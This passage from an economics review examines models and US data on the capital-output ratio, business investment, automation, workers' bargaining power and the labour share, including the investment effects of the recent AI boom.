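K/Y rises by 10% in the second row and falls by 5% in the third, with or without the adjustment cost. In the table, we value machines at their purchase price. If we count installation as part of the capital, K/Y with the cost starts at 1.57 instead of 1.43, but the percentage changes are the same.

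The multiplier changes if a shock alters growth or depreciation, because convex adjustment costs depend on the ratio of investment to capital, I/K. With c at 12, one more percentage point of growth adds 12 cents to the cost of installing the last dollar of machinery. But in most of the models discussed so far, neither automation nor bargaining power changes long-run growth.

### Projects that take time to finish

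Firms also have to wait for new capital. Jacobo's 2022 model represents this with a technology from Lucca (2007), *Resuscitating Time-to-Build*. A firm runs many investment projects at once. It chooses each project's size at the start, spends on it every month and cannot change its size until it is complete. Each month a project has the same probability π of finishing, however long ago it began. Projects complement one another, as a factory hall and its machines do, so a balanced mix yields more usable capital than a lot of one kind.

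Let T be the spending needed for one unit of finished capital. Without growth,

T = π^(−ε/(ε−1))

where ε is the elasticity of substitution between projects, which is lower when they complement each other more. Jacobo sets π at 0.12, so that a project takes a little over eight months on average, and ε at 5.84. T is then 12.9. This is the product of 8.3, the average number of monthly payments, and 1.55, which reflects the loss from completing only some kinds of project in any month.

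In the notation of the general formula, Jacobo's steady-state equations (30a) and (30c) are

marginal product of capital = T · (1 + μ) · δ

I/Y = (g + δ) · T · a · A^(σ−1) · (T · (1 + μ) · δ)^(−σ)

With growth, T has a few more terms. Some of their exponents have the wrong sign in the paper's main text but are correct in the proofs.

T appears twice in the second equation. Each unit of finished capital requires more spending, but firms also use fewer units. Jacobo then sets the productivity of capital, A, equal to T · δ, and T cancels:

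I/Y = a · (1 + μ)^(−σ) · (g + δ)/δ

With this choice of A, the investment share would be the same if projects took two months or two years.

Even without that choice, T could not reverse the effects of automation or bargaining power, because neither shock changes the factors that determine it. These are the completion probability, how much projects complement each other, and the growth of output and of the technology for making machines. Jacobo's derivation assumes that owners don't discount the future. If they did, T would also depend on their discount factor, which neither shock changes.

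In Jacobo's 2023 model, firms turn output into capital at a fixed rate, with no installation costs and no delay while projects are completed. Both shocks still move the capital-output ratio in the same directions. The two models are too similar for this to be independent evidence, but it confirms that the results don't come from time-to-build.

### Checking the calibration

Jacobo's 2022 table of monthly parameters lists 0.0167, labelled as 2% a year, for both the growth of labour productivity and the fall in machine prices. But 0.0167 a month is about 20% a year, and the correct monthly figure for 2% is 0.00167. The table's depreciation rate, 0.0079 a month for 10% a year, is right, so the error is probably a misplaced decimal point.

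The error barely changes T, which is 13.0 at the printed rates and 12.9 at the correct ones. But using the printed growth rate would make the investment share about 2.6 times too large, because g also appears in g + δ.

Jacobo reports that the calibration gives a marginal product of capital of about 0.14, in line with the annual estimates in Caselli and Feyrer (2007). But the equation uses the monthly depreciation rate, so 0.14 is the monthly product of a unit of capital that costs 12.9 units of output. Per dollar of capital, this is about 1.1% a month, or 13% a year. The calibration therefore fits the annual estimates, but only because T happens to be close to the number of months in a year.

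With a monthly completion probability of 0.12, firms finish 78% of their projects within a year and 99% within three, so time-to-build of this length cannot explain trends that last for decades.

### When a transition looks like a steady state

Transitions can be very slow in the growth model of Heer and colleagues. Firms use traditional capital, such as buildings and ordinary machinery, together with labour and robots, which are perfect substitutes for each other. Traditional capital and robots both have the installation costs described above. The economy starts in 1965 without robots, and its tax rates and population growth match actual US values until 2010.

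In the model, the labour share falls from 62% to 57% between 1965 and 2015, as it did in the data. It then keeps falling until people stop working altogether in 2132, so an observer in the model's 2015 would be wrong to conclude that automation had moved the economy to a new steady state with a somewhat lower labour share. Heer and colleagues had to continue the simulation to 2175 before the economy was within 0.001% of its final path.

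K/Y changes just as slowly. In the long run, capital's share of income rises from 38% to 100% while the user cost hardly changes, so K/Y rises from 0.91 to about 2.3. By 2015, income from robots is only about 5% of output and the model's equations put K/Y at around 1.0, so roughly a tenth of the long-run increase has occurred after fifty years.

In principle, an investment share above (g + δ) × K/Y indicates that such a transition is still under way, but the gap is hard to detect when the change is slow. If K/Y is 1.5 and rises by 0.25% a year, the investment share is only about 0.4 percentage points above its steady-state value, and it often moves by more than that from one year to the next.

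The model's fit to the US labour share is weaker evidence than it looks, because Heer and colleagues chose the productivity of robots so that the labour share would reach 57% in 2010. The slow fall in the labour share also depends on that choice. When they instead assume that a unit of robot capital does as much work as a unit of labour, and lower overall productivity to match, it drops to 46% within a year.

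In the model, taxes account for most of the fall in the labour share. From 1965 to 2010, the effective tax rate on capital income fell from 47% to 37%, while the rate on labour income rose from 18% to 29%. If both had stayed at their 1965 levels, the labour share in 2015 would have been 60.9%. In the general formula, a lower tax on capital lowers R. It also makes robots cheaper relative to workers, so a change in the user cost may have caused part of the rise in a.

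### What if robots are especially hard to install?

An adjustment cost that applies equally to all capital affects the level of K/Y. If it applies only to robots, it also affects the choice between a robot and a worker, and therefore *a*. Fornino and Manera (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Work*, study this choice in a model where robots and workers are perfect substitutes and robots are cheaper to run. Without adjustment costs, firms in this model would automate completely.

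In the model, firms face unpredictable demand. They can hire and dismiss workers immediately, but the cost of installing robots rises with the square of the number installed. A firm therefore keeps some robots running all the time and hires workers when demand is high. Even with steady demand, a firm would keep some workers if installation were expensive enough, because it has to pay to install new robots whenever old ones wear out.

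The largest number of robots that a firm will maintain is

N = [ S/(ρ + δ) − p ] / (ψ · δ)

The firm adds robots until the discounted savings from the last one, S/(ρ + δ), equal its price, p, plus the cost of installing it, ψ · δ · N. Here S is what one robot saves in wages each year, net of its running costs, ρ is the discount rate, and ψ determines how quickly installation costs rise.

Fornino and Manera fitted the model to robot adoption in 13 US manufacturing industries. They found that almost all firms were close to this limit and still employed workers. In the car industry, the model puts total installation costs at 3.3 times the purchase price. They did not fit the model to this ratio, but it is close to the actual ratio for a spot-welding robot in 2014, which cost about $33,000 to buy and another $100,000 to set up.

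Total installation costs rise with the square of the number of robots installed, so the last robot costs twice as much to install as the average one. At a price of $33,000 per robot, the last one costs about $217,000 to install, so its savings must be worth $250,000. If robots became free and wages didn't change, the firm would want only 15% more of them. A 25% fall in ψ, which scales installation costs, would increase the number by 33%.

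The effects on employment follow the same pattern. In the model, a 70% fall in the price of robots reduces manufacturing employment by 0.11%, while a 70% fall in installation costs reduces it by about 1%. If workers became 70% less productive relative to robots, employment would fall by 20%. Each figure comes from changing one factor alone, and Fornino and Manera warn that the effects reinforce each other.

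Bargaining power can affect the number of robots in two opposite ways. Higher wages raise S, so firms want more robots. But workers with more bargaining power can also capture more of the gain after the firm has invested, and this hold-up is worse because programming and safety barriers have little resale value. Suppose the firm could recover only the robot's $33,000 purchase price. By the hold-up formula, the whole system must earn $158,000 over its life if workers can capture 20% of the gain, and $144,000 if they can capture 10%. Reducing workers' bargaining power would then make robots more attractive, unless wages also fell enough to offset the lower hold-up.

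Job protection can slow automation at first but increase it in the long run. In an illustrative version of their model, Fornino and Manera make hiring and firing costly too, and let the price of robots fall suddenly to zero. At first, firms with strict job protection replace workers more slowly. After about ten years they employ fewer people than firms in a flexible labour market, and they end up almost fully automated. If the price falls gradually, they start buying robots earlier. As in Caballero and Hammour's model, protecting jobs eventually leads firms to use more capital per worker, but a study of only the first few years after a sudden fall in price would find the opposite.

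Industrial robots are too few to have much effect on the economy-wide K/Y. The United States had fewer than two per thousand workers in 2010. At $133,000 each, including installation, they were worth less than $300 per worker, or well under 1% of annual output. Even ten times as many would have raised K/Y by less than 0.03. If automation has noticeably raised the US ratio, most of the increase must have come from other equipment and software, for which installation costs may be quite different.

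## What have the two ratios done in the United States since the 1940s?

The capital-output ratio of American business was about 9% higher in 2024 than in 1950, but it moved up and down by much more than that in between. Gross business investment rose from 10% of output in 1950 to about 14% in 1980 and has had little trend since. Net investment is lower than it was in 1980.

Business capital here means privately owned offices, factories, machines, software and research, but not houses. The table's figures for the year-end capital stock (*Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*), gross investment (*Private Nonresidential Fixed Investment*) and net investment (*Net fixed investment*) come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Y is gross domestic product (GDP), from the Federal Reserve's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions*. The last column is depreciation divided by the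 capital stock.

| | K/Y | Gross I/Y | Net I/Y | Depreciation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1.12 | 10.0% | 3.6% | 5.7% |
| 1980 | 1.33 | 14.2% | 4.9% | 7.0% |
| 2000 | 1.13 | 14.6% | 4.8% | 8.6% |
| 2019 | 1.23 | 13.9% | 3.1% | 8.8% |
| 2024 | 1.23 | 13.7% | 2.8% | 8.9% |

These ratios are lower than the 1.5 in earlier examples because GDP includes things that business capital doesn't produce, such as public schooling and the use of homes. If businesses produced three-quarters of GDP, their capital in 2024 would be worth about 1.6 times their own output.

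K/Y fell to 0.99 in 1966, rose to 1.37 in 1982, fell back to 1.13 in 1999 and reached 1.27 in 2008. The measured change up to 2024 therefore depends on the starting year. K/Y rose by 24% from 1966 to 2024 but fell by 11% from 1982 to 2024.

### Why has net investment fallen when gross investment hasn't?

Investment varies a lot over the business cycle, so averages over decades are more informative than single years.

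| | Gross I/Y | Net I/Y | Depreciation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 10.2% | 3.4% | 6.2% |
| 1960s | 11.0% | 4.0% | 6.7% |
| 1970s | 12.2% | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| 1980s | 13.6% | 4.1% | 7.5% |
| 1990s | 12.6% | 3.3% | 8.2% |
| 2000s | 12.9% | 2.9% | 8.4% |
| 2010s | 13.2% | 2.6% | 8.6% |
| 2020–24 | 13.5% | 2.5% | 8.7% |

Businesses spent almost the same share of GDP on new capital in the early 2020s as in the 1980s, but more of it went to replacing old capital. Suppose a company owns $1 million of capital and invests $130,000 a year. If its capital depreciates at 7.5% a year, replacement costs $75,000 and the company adds $55,000 to its stock. If it moves some of its capital from buildings into software and the depreciation rate rises to 9%, replacement costs $90,000 and the same investment adds only $40,000.

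American businesses have shifted away from structures, which made up 69% of their capital in 1948, according to the Federal Reserve's *Private Domestic Sectors; Nonresidential Structures, Current Cost Basis, Level*, and 59% in 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. If structures lose 3% of their value a year, all other business capital lost about 11% a year in 1948 and 17% in 2024. On that assumption, the shift explains about a quarter of the increase in the overall depreciation rate. The remainder of the increase comes from changes within other capital, as computers, software and research replaced longer-lived machinery.

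Shorter-lived capital doesn't by itself lower net investment in a steady state, because net I/Y equals g × K/Y, which doesn't include depreciation. Firms could have kept their capital growing at the old rate by spending more in total. Instead, the amount that net investment added to the US business capital stock fell from about 3.2% a year in the 1980s to 2.0% a year in 2020–24. Gross investment held steady because faster depreciation raised it while slower growth of the capital stock lowered it.

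Net investment is also the less certain of the two figures, because statisticians can observe what firms spend but must estimate depreciation from assumptions about how long assets last. If firms use their software longer than statisticians assume, net investment has fallen by less than the table shows.

### How much of the change is in prices?

K/Y in current prices can rise even if firms install no new capital. Between the end of 2020 and the end of 2022, the value of business capital rose by $6.7 trillion. Net investment was $1.2 trillion, and higher prices account for the other $5.5 trillion (82%). Inflation raised GDP too, so K/Y rose only from 1.26 to 1.29. By 2024 K/Y had fallen to 1.23.

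Inflation had a larger effect in the 1970s. K/Y jumped from 1.09 to 1.23 in 1974 alone, and about four-fifths of that year's increase in the value of capital came from prices. Part of the jump occurred because the Bureau of Economic Analysis values capital at year-end prices, whereas GDP reflects prices over the whole year, so rapid inflation makes K/Y look too high. Averaging the stocks at the start and end of the year lowers K/Y from 1.33 to 1.24 in 1980 but only from 1.23 to 1.21 in 2024, which removes most of the apparent fall since 1980.

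Business investment rose from 11.5% of GDP in 1967 to 13.6% in 2017 in current prices, an increase of less than a fifth. In constant 2017 prices, its share more than doubled, from about 6.3% to 13.6%, because capital goods became cheaper relative to other output. The 1967 constant-price share is based on investment of $311 billion, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Private Nonresidential Fixed Investment*, and GDP of roughly $4.9 trillion. The two measures give the same share in 2017 because that is the base year.

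The level of a constant-price share means little because it depends on the base year. With 1967 as the base, the share would have risen from 11.5% to about 25%, which is the same proportional increase. That increase shows that firms now get far more equipment for each dollar of output.

### Does it matter whether housing and government are included?

Including housing roughly doubles K/Y and changes the trends in both ratios. The next table adds the Bureau of Economic Analysis' series for all private capital and the investment shares from its *Shares of gross domestic product*.

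| | Business K/Y | All private K/Y | Business I/Y | All private I/Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1.12 | 2.19 | 10.0% | 16.9% |
| 1980 | 1.33 | 2.49 | 14.2% | 18.8% |
| 2000 | 1.13 | 2.09 | 14.6% | 19.4% |
| 2019 | 1.23 | 2.30 | 13.9% | 17.7% |
| 2024 | 1.23 | 2.40 | 13.7% | 17.8% |

From 2000 to 2024, K/Y rose by 15% with housing and by 8% without it. Housing accounts for about 70% of the increase in the ratio that includes it. These figures value houses at their rebuilding cost and exclude land, so a measure based on market prices could show a different trend.

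Including housing has the opposite effect on the investment share and removes most of its long-run rise. Business investment was almost four percentage points of GDP higher in 2024 than in 1950, but total private investment was less than one point higher because home building fell from 6.9% of GDP to 4.1%.

Whether government capital is counted matters most for comparisons with the 1940s. At the end of 1945, governments owned 52% of the country's nonresidential capital, judging by the total in the Federal Reserve's *All Domestic Sectors; Nonresidential Structures, Equipment, and Intellectual Property Products*. By 2019 their share was 37%, based on the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Private and government fixed assets*. Private nonresidential capital rose 55%, from 0.79 times GDP just after the war to 1.23 in 2019. With government capital included, the ratio rose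 only 16%, from 1.66 to 1.93. Much of the early rise in business K/Y therefore reflects a change in who owned the country's capital.

### Software and research

American statisticians began to count software as investment in 1999 and research in 2013, and revised the earlier figures to match. Before that, they treated them mostly as running costs. This change can affect both ratios.

Suppose a company sells services worth $100 million a year. It owns machines worth $150 million, spends $10 million a year on new ones, and pays $70 million a year in wages, including $20 million to programmers who write software for the company's own use. Output is $100 million if that software counts as a running cost, but $120 million if it counts as an investment, because the company has then also produced an asset worth $20 million. With depreciation of 24% a year and no growth, the company's stock of software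 is worth about $83 million.

| | Software as a cost | Software as investment |
|---|---|---|
| K/Y | 1.50 | 1.94 |
| Gross I/Y | 10% | 25% |
| Labour share | 70% | 58% |

The US national accounts now treat spending on software, research and artistic works as investment rather than as a cost. In *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020) found that this change accounts for the entire long-run decline in the US labour share.

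The decline is still real, because a program that a company uses for years is an asset and should have been counted as one in the old accounts. But the result depends on assigning all the extra income to capital. If programmers and researchers receive part of that income, for example through company shares, the labour share has fallen by less than the official figures show.

The same choice affects K/Y. Software, research and other intellectual property were worth $7.1 trillion in 2024, or 24% of GDP, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026). Subtracting all of it from business capital would lower K/Y from 1.23 to about 1.0. The correct figure would be somewhat higher, because governments own some of this property and excluding it would also reduce GDP. Even so, business K/Y would probably be no higher now than in 1950, when firms owned little software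 or research.

### The labour share and the return on capital

The labour share has fallen on every measure in the table, but by different amounts. The first two rows come from *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026), and the others come from studies discussed in earlier sections.

| Source | Period | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Autor and Kausik, Bureau of Labor Statistics figures | 1987–2019 | 67.8% to 58.4% |
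| Autor and Kausik, series used in their estimates | 1954–2019 | down about 0.1% a year, or 6% in total |
| Heer and colleagues | 1965–2015 | 62% to 57% |
| Moll and colleagues, as 100% minus capital's share | 1980–2014 | 65.5% to about 57% |

Part of the difference comes from the start dates. Jacobo describes a labour share that rose slightly from the late 1940s to the mid-1970s, so a study that begins in the 1980s starts closer to the peak. The measures also cover different parts of the economy and divide the income of the self-employed between labour and capital in different ways.

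The fall in labour's share is smaller if we subtract depreciation, which is not income that anyone can spend. Business depreciation rose from 6.7% of GDP in 1965 to 10.7% in 2015. If we treat the figures of Heer and colleagues as shares of GDP, labour's share fell by five percentage points over the same period. The rise in depreciation accounts for about four of those points, so owners gained little extra net income.

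There is less agreement about the return on capital. The three measures that Moll and colleagues calculated rose by one to two percentage points between 1970 and 2020. Jacobo's μ, which is profit divided by the cost of wages and depreciation, fell from the 1950s to the late 1970s and has recovered steadily since the early 1980s. But Jacobo reports in the 2022 paper that profit relative to the capital stock was roughly constant after the 1980s. μ can rise while the return on capital stays constant if K/Y also rises. For example, if μ rises from 20% to 25%, profit rises from 16.7% to 20% of output. If K/Y rises from 1.4 to 1.68 at the same time, owners still earn 11.9% on their capital.

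Whether profitability has recovered therefore depends on what we divide profit by. None of these measures separates the user cost R from the profit wedge M.

### Which industries does Jacobo include?

Jacobo's figures cover only part of the economy. Both papers use experimental industry accounts for 1947–2016 that the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles with the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The papers include manufacturing, construction, utilities, trade, transport, information, restaurants and hotels, and some other services. They leave out finance and real estate, education and health, and professional services, and mining isn't on their lists of included industries.

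Jacobo leaves out the main service industries, as Basu and Foley (2013) did, because statisticians have to impute much of their output. For example, they calculate a bank's output partly from the gap between the interest it charges borrowers and the interest it pays depositors. Jacobo argues that this gap has no direct relation to the production of goods and services. Many economists would object that a hospital or an engineering firm produces something just as real as a restaurant does.

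K/Y in the included industries averages about 1.5, close to the ratio for all corporations. In the same accounts, the ratio for the whole nonfarm economy is about 1.66 times as high, or roughly 2.5. Housing, which is part of the real estate industry, probably explains much of the gap, though Jacobo suspects problems with the data for the excluded industries.

The timing is more similar. Jacobo reports that all three series follow a similar pattern, and that K/Y in the included industries has risen since the late 1960s. Economy-wide business K/Y also rose, by about 25% from its low in 1966 to 2016, but most of that rise happened by 1974.

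Leaving out labour-intensive services can still make the rise look larger. Suppose K/Y rises from 1.5 to 1.7 in the included industries, while services with a K/Y of 0.5 grow from 10% to 25% of output. The combined ratio is 1.4 at both the start and the end.

Jacobo's definition of capital also steepens the trend slightly, because it adds the year's depreciation back to the net stock. At economy-wide depreciation rates, this would raise K/Y by 5.7% in 1950 and 8.9% in 2024, which by itself would make the long-run increase about three percentage points larger.

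The choice of industries has a greater effect on the labour share. In professional services, company management, education and health combined, the labour share rose from about 40% in 1950 to about 90% in the 1990s. Such a large change suggests that the data for these industries are unreliable, as Jacobo argues. When these industries and finance are excluded, the labour share starts to fall clearly in the early 1980s, whereas several broader measures fall clearly only after 2000. The whole decline is in the share that goes to workers without a college degree.

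The date matters because unions and the minimum wage also weakened in the 1980s. A sample that leaves out the industries where the labour share rose makes the two declines look more closely connected. Jacobo acknowledges that the accounts rest on "some sketchy assumptions" but notes that no other source covers the whole postwar period in such detail.

### Investment during the AI boom

Spending on AI has so far raised the business investment share only slightly. The share was 13.7% of GDP in 2024, 13.8% in 2025, and 14.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. That is below the 14.7% reached in 1981 and the 14.6% reached in 2000.

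The mix of investment has changed more than the total. Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, investment in structures fell from 3.0% to 2.7% of GDP, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, while investment in equipment, software and research rose from 10.8% to 11.4%. Data-centre buildings count as structures, but most spending on data centres goes on the computers inside them. The Census Bureau put spending on data-centre construction at an annual rate of about $40 billion in mid-2025, or little more than 0.1% of GDP.

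Total business investment rose by $228 billion in 2025. Equipment investment, which also includes vehicles and ordinary machinery, rose from 5.1% to 5.3% of GDP, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. This implies that equipment accounted for roughly 60% of the increase, but the percentages are rounded, so its share could be anywhere from about half to three-quarters.

The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was about 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. The 92% figure overstates what this investment added to American output, because the United States imports many of the chips and servers, and imports are subtracted from GDP. Business investment of all kinds contributed 0.56 percentage points to real GDP growth in 2025 as a whole, compared with 0.97 points in 2023, according to the Bureau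 of Economic Analysis' *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product*.

Net investment in equipment rose 39% in 2025, from $235 billion to $326 billion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private domestic investment*. But that was only 1.1% of GDP, about the same as in 2019 and less than half the 2.4% of 2000. Replacement costs are also rising. Private depreciation was 6.4% higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, based on the Bureau's *Consumption of fixed capital*.

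The capital-output ratio barely changed in 2025. According to Federal Reserve figures for the whole country, including housing and government, equipment and intellectual property rose from 0.610 to 0.617 times GDP. Structures fell by more than that relative to GDP, so the total ratio slipped from 3.12 to 3.11.

Even a much larger boom would have a limited effect, because computers wear out quickly. Suppose AI permanently raises investment in computers by 1% of GDP. With depreciation of 20% a year and growth of 2%, K/Y eventually rises by 0.01/(0.20 + 0.02), or about 0.045. The same spending on buildings that depreciate by 3% a year would raise it by 0.20. If the extra spending on computers lasts only three years, K/Y rises by about 0.024, then loses most of that gain over the next five years.

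A few years of high investment could reflect either a permanent or a temporary change. When a company first fills a data centre, almost all its spending adds to the capital stock. The investment share stays higher permanently only if the company keeps replacing those computers as they wear out, and most of the computers bought in 2025 won't need replacing until around 2030. Quarterly growth rates are even less informative because they vary so much. Business investment added 1.9 percentage points to the annualised growth of private fixed investment in the last quarter of 2025 and 8.0 points in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Contributions to percent change in real private fixed investment*.

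The computer and internet boom of the 1990s lasted longer but had no permanent effect on either ratio. Business investment rose from 11.4% of GDP in 1992 to 14.6% in 2000, then fell to 12.0% by 2003. The capital-output ratio was 1.15 in 1992, 1.13 in 2000 and 1.14 in 2003.

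## Can automation or bargaining power account for the US record?

Neither automation nor bargaining power alone can account for the whole US record. In Jacobo's two papers, changes in workers' bargaining power explain the long swings in profits and unemployment since the 1940s, while automation explains the growth of capital and investment. Bergholt and colleagues use a different method and also find a large role for automation, but they estimate that bargaining power has almost no lasting effect on the labour share. The agreement on automation is weaker evidence than it appears, because Jacobo infers the amount of automation from the same capital data that automation is supposed to explain.

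### Five snapshots of the economy

In the 2022 paper, Jacobo treats the years around 1950, 1963, 1980, 1998 and 2010 as separate steady states. For each one, he chooses the share of tasks that machines perform and the strength of labour institutions so that the model reproduces the five-year averages of μ (the ratio of profit to costs) and capital's cost share, which he measures as depreciation divided by output.

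He then changes one force and holds the other constant. For example, to estimate the effect of automation alone after 1980, he takes the model economy of 1978–83 and sets automation to the level that fits 1996–2001.

| | Automation alone | Bargaining power alone |
|---|---|---|
| Profitability (μ) | Misses the recovery after 1980 | Follows the data |
| Unemployment | Misses the fall after 1980 | Follows the data |
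| Labour share | Explains much of the fall after 2000 | Follows the data |
| Capital's cost share | Follows the data | Too low after 1980 |
| Investment share | Follows the data | Too low after 1980 |

In Jacobo's models, the investment share falls when workers lose bargaining power. That alone would have lowered the share after 1980, but it rose in the industries he studies. But the predicted fall is small. With σ at 0.6, a rise in μ from 20% to 30% lowers the investment share by 4.7%, for example from 14% of output to 13.3%. Bargaining power can't change the share much in either direction, so automation has to explain almost all of the actual change.

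When both forces change, the model fits nearly everything, but mostly by construction. At each date, Jacobo adjusts two numbers to match two targets. The labour share then follows from arithmetic, because all output goes to wages, depreciation or profit. If μ is 20%, wages and depreciation together make up 83.3% of output, so if depreciation is 12%, wages must be 71.3%. The investment share also follows, because in the model's steady state it is a fixed multiple of the depreciation share.

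Unemployment is a better test because Jacobo doesn't use it to choose either number. The model reproduces the main movements in unemployment and in the number of vacancies per unemployed worker.

### Matching unemployment instead of profit

In the 2023 paper, Jacobo does the reverse, choosing workers' strength so that the model matches unemployment and then checking what it predicts for profit. Workers are weaker in this version when firms can more easily find other applicants for the same job.

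The unemployment rate he matches is the square root of the product of the actual unemployment rate and the vacancy rate. This estimates the unemployment rate at which the economy wastes the least labour on job search and recruiting. The result is 4% when unemployment and vacancies are both 4%, and it is still 4% if a recession raises unemployment to 8% and cuts vacancies to 2%, so the measure leaves out much of the business cycle.

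Jacobo compares three simulated paths with the postwar data. In the first, only automation and productivity growth change. In the second, only labour institutions, including union membership and unemployment benefits, change. In the third, everything changes.

When only technology changes, the model doesn't reproduce the fall in profitability before the 1980s, the recovery afterwards, or the changes in unemployment and vacancies. Changing only institutions moves profitability in the right direction, but its fall between the 1950s and the late 1970s is too small. The model also doesn't match the path of the capital-output ratio with institutions alone, but it matches perfectly once automation can change too.

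Each explanation fits a different measure of the labour share. The technology path matches the Penn World Table, an international database, while the institutions path follows the US industry accounts. The labour share is therefore little help in choosing between the two explanations.

Jacobo concludes that the rise and fall of worker power was probably the major structural change in the postwar economy. The main evidence is that profitability was low in the decades when unemployment was high. The 2022 paper matches profit and predicts unemployment, the 2023 paper does the reverse, and both predictions are roughly right.

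Weaker bargaining power for workers would produce this pattern by making hiring more profitable, but other causes could too. High interest rates and recession reduced both profits and employment in the early 1980s. Jacobo's condition for steady growth fails in those years, so treating them as a steady state is doubtful. The square-root measure also rises when unemployment and vacancies are both high, which happens when firms and workers have more trouble finding each other. Jacobo keeps the efficiency of this matching constant, so such a change would appear in his calibration as an increase in workers' bargaining power.

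He also compares the inferred strength of workers with the history of labour policy. In the 2022 paper, inferred strength rises in the 1950s, after a 1948 contract between General Motors and the car workers' union introduced automatic cost-of-living increases. By the early 1960s, more than half of union contracts included such increases. Inferred strength rises again as social programmes expand in the 1960s and 1970s, then falls from the early 1980s along with union membership and the real minimum wage.

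This history supports Jacobo's interpretation, but many other things also rose until the 1970s and fell afterwards. One is Soviet income per person relative to American income. The 2023 paper uses this ratio to measure the communist threat, which may have made governments more generous to workers. Union membership is also an input to the 2023 model, so it is only a partly independent check.

### Inferring automation from the capital-output ratio

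Nobody directly observes the share of tasks that machines perform. Equation (16) of the 2023 paper calculates it by rearranging the demand for capital. In the notation of the general formula,

a = K/Y · A^(1−σ) · ((1 + μ) · δ)^σ

K/Y and μ come from the data, and the other terms on the right are constants. If we put the resulting value of a back into the general formula, we get the original K/Y, provided the model also matches μ in the data. The match would have been just as good if K/Y had fallen by half or moved at random.

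Anything else that changes K/Y therefore counts as automation. If shops need more warehouses because their customers buy online, or if building costs rise faster than other prices, a goes up. It also goes up when profitability rises and K/Y stays the same. If μ rises from 20% to 30%, for example, the equation implies that automation has increased by 5%.

Jacobo repeats the exercise with σ at 1.2, adjusting another parameter to keep the average labour share at about 63%, and reports roughly the same conclusions. The K/Y result had to stay the same because equation (16) gives the observed ratio whatever the value of σ. Only the inferred amount of automation changes. The same rise in μ at a constant K/Y now implies 10% more automation instead of 5%.

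The treatment of depreciation matters more. In the 2022 paper, Jacobo infers automation from depreciation as a share of output and assumes a constant depreciation rate of 10% a year, so if capital starts to wear out faster, this looks like automation. In the 2023 paper, he starts from K/Y and assumes a constant rate of 7%, which ignores faster depreciation. Neither method is quite right, because the formula implies that firms hold less capital when it wears out faster.

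The figures for all American business show how much this can matter. Between 1980 and 2019, K/Y fell from 1.33 to 1.23 and the depreciation rate rose from 7.0% to 8.8%. With σ at 0.6 and μ unchanged, the calculation gives

| Treatment of depreciation | Change in automation, 1980–2019 |
|---|---|
| As in the 2022 paper | +16% |
| As in the 2023 paper | −8% |
| Actual depreciation rates | +6% |

A rise in μ would add the same percentage to each. Jacobo's narrower set of industries would give different figures, but an estimate whose sign depends on how depreciation is treated isn't a reliable measure of automation.

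The assumed 10% depreciation rate also makes the 2022 model underestimate the level of K/Y, as Jacobo acknowledges. If depreciation is 12% of output, K/Y is 1.2 at a 10% rate but 1.5 at an 8% rate. He kept the higher rate because a lower one would have required owners to save an even larger share of their profits.

Two errors in the 2023 paper's description of the calibration don't seem to affect its results. The paper gives monthly depreciation as 0.056%, although 7% a year is about 0.6% a month. The appendix also divides the annual capital-output ratio by 12 to get a monthly one, when it should multiply, because a month's output is a twelfth of a year's. With both corrected, the formula gives values of a between 0.12 and 0.14 at plausible levels of μ, close to the average of 0.12 that Jacobo reports.

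### Do patents confirm the rise in automation?

Patents provide a more independent check because they don't enter equation (16). Jacobo compares his estimates with two measures of automation in US patents. A patent for a machine that packs boxes would count as automation, for instance, but a patent for a stronger glue for the boxes would not. Mann and Püttmann (2021) built one measure from the texts of patents, and Dechezleprêtre, Hémous, Olsen and Zanella (2019) built the other from the patents of individual firms.

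Jacobo (2022) finds that automation grew relatively little on all measures between the early 1980s and the late 1990s, then strongly in the 2000s. Jones and Liu's calculation, which uses productivity and the labour share instead of K/Y, also shows a surge between 2000 and 2010.

However, the share of patents that concern automation describes what inventors are currently working on, while Jacobo's a describes how many tasks machines already perform. If the patent share rises from 30% to 40% and stays there, machines should keep taking over tasks for many years, so the theory doesn't quite predict a close match between the two lines on a graph. Firms may also wait decades to use an invention, or use it mainly abroad.

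In the 2023 paper, Jacobo scales the patent series to start at the same value as his own, so only their shapes can be compared. The comparison supports the view that automation accelerated in the 2000s, but we can't tell from it whether automation raised K/Y by 2% or by 20%.

Jacobo suggests that automation slowed after 1980 partly because weaker labour institutions held down wages. His 2022 calibration doesn't produce this effect. In the model, around 1980, machines would have been cheaper than workers in about twice as many tasks as machines could technically perform, so firms would have automated every task they could even if wages had been somewhat lower. Wages could still have affected automation by influencing what engineers chose to invent, but the model doesn't include this.

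### Identifying shocks by their effects

Bergholt and colleagues avoid having to measure automation by using quarterly US data from 1983 to 2018 on output, hourly wages, hours worked and corporate profits. They first estimate how each variable normally depends on the recent past of all four. They then identify surprises, such as a quarter in which wages grew more slowly than predicted, and attribute them to four types of shock, based on what each should do to the economy after 16 quarters.

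| Shock | Output | Wages | Hours | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker bargaining power | Up | Down | Up | No rule |
| Automation | Up | Down | Down | No rule |
| More competition between firms | Up | Up | No rule | Down |
| Better technology for making capital goods | Up | Up | No rule | Up |

Weaker bargaining power and automation both lower wages, but firms hire more people when labour gets cheaper and fewer when machines replace workers. Bergholt and colleagues simulated their growth model 10,000 times, with σ anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, to check that such patterns don't depend on particular parameter values. The patterns held after 16 quarters in nearly all simulations.

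In their estimates, automation accounts for over 80% of unexpected changes in the labour share in the short run and at least half over longer periods. Changes in firms' market power account for most of the rest in the long run. Bargaining power has some effect at first, but its contribution becomes negligible. When workers lose bargaining power, the labour share falls immediately, but the central estimate of the effect then shrinks towards zero.

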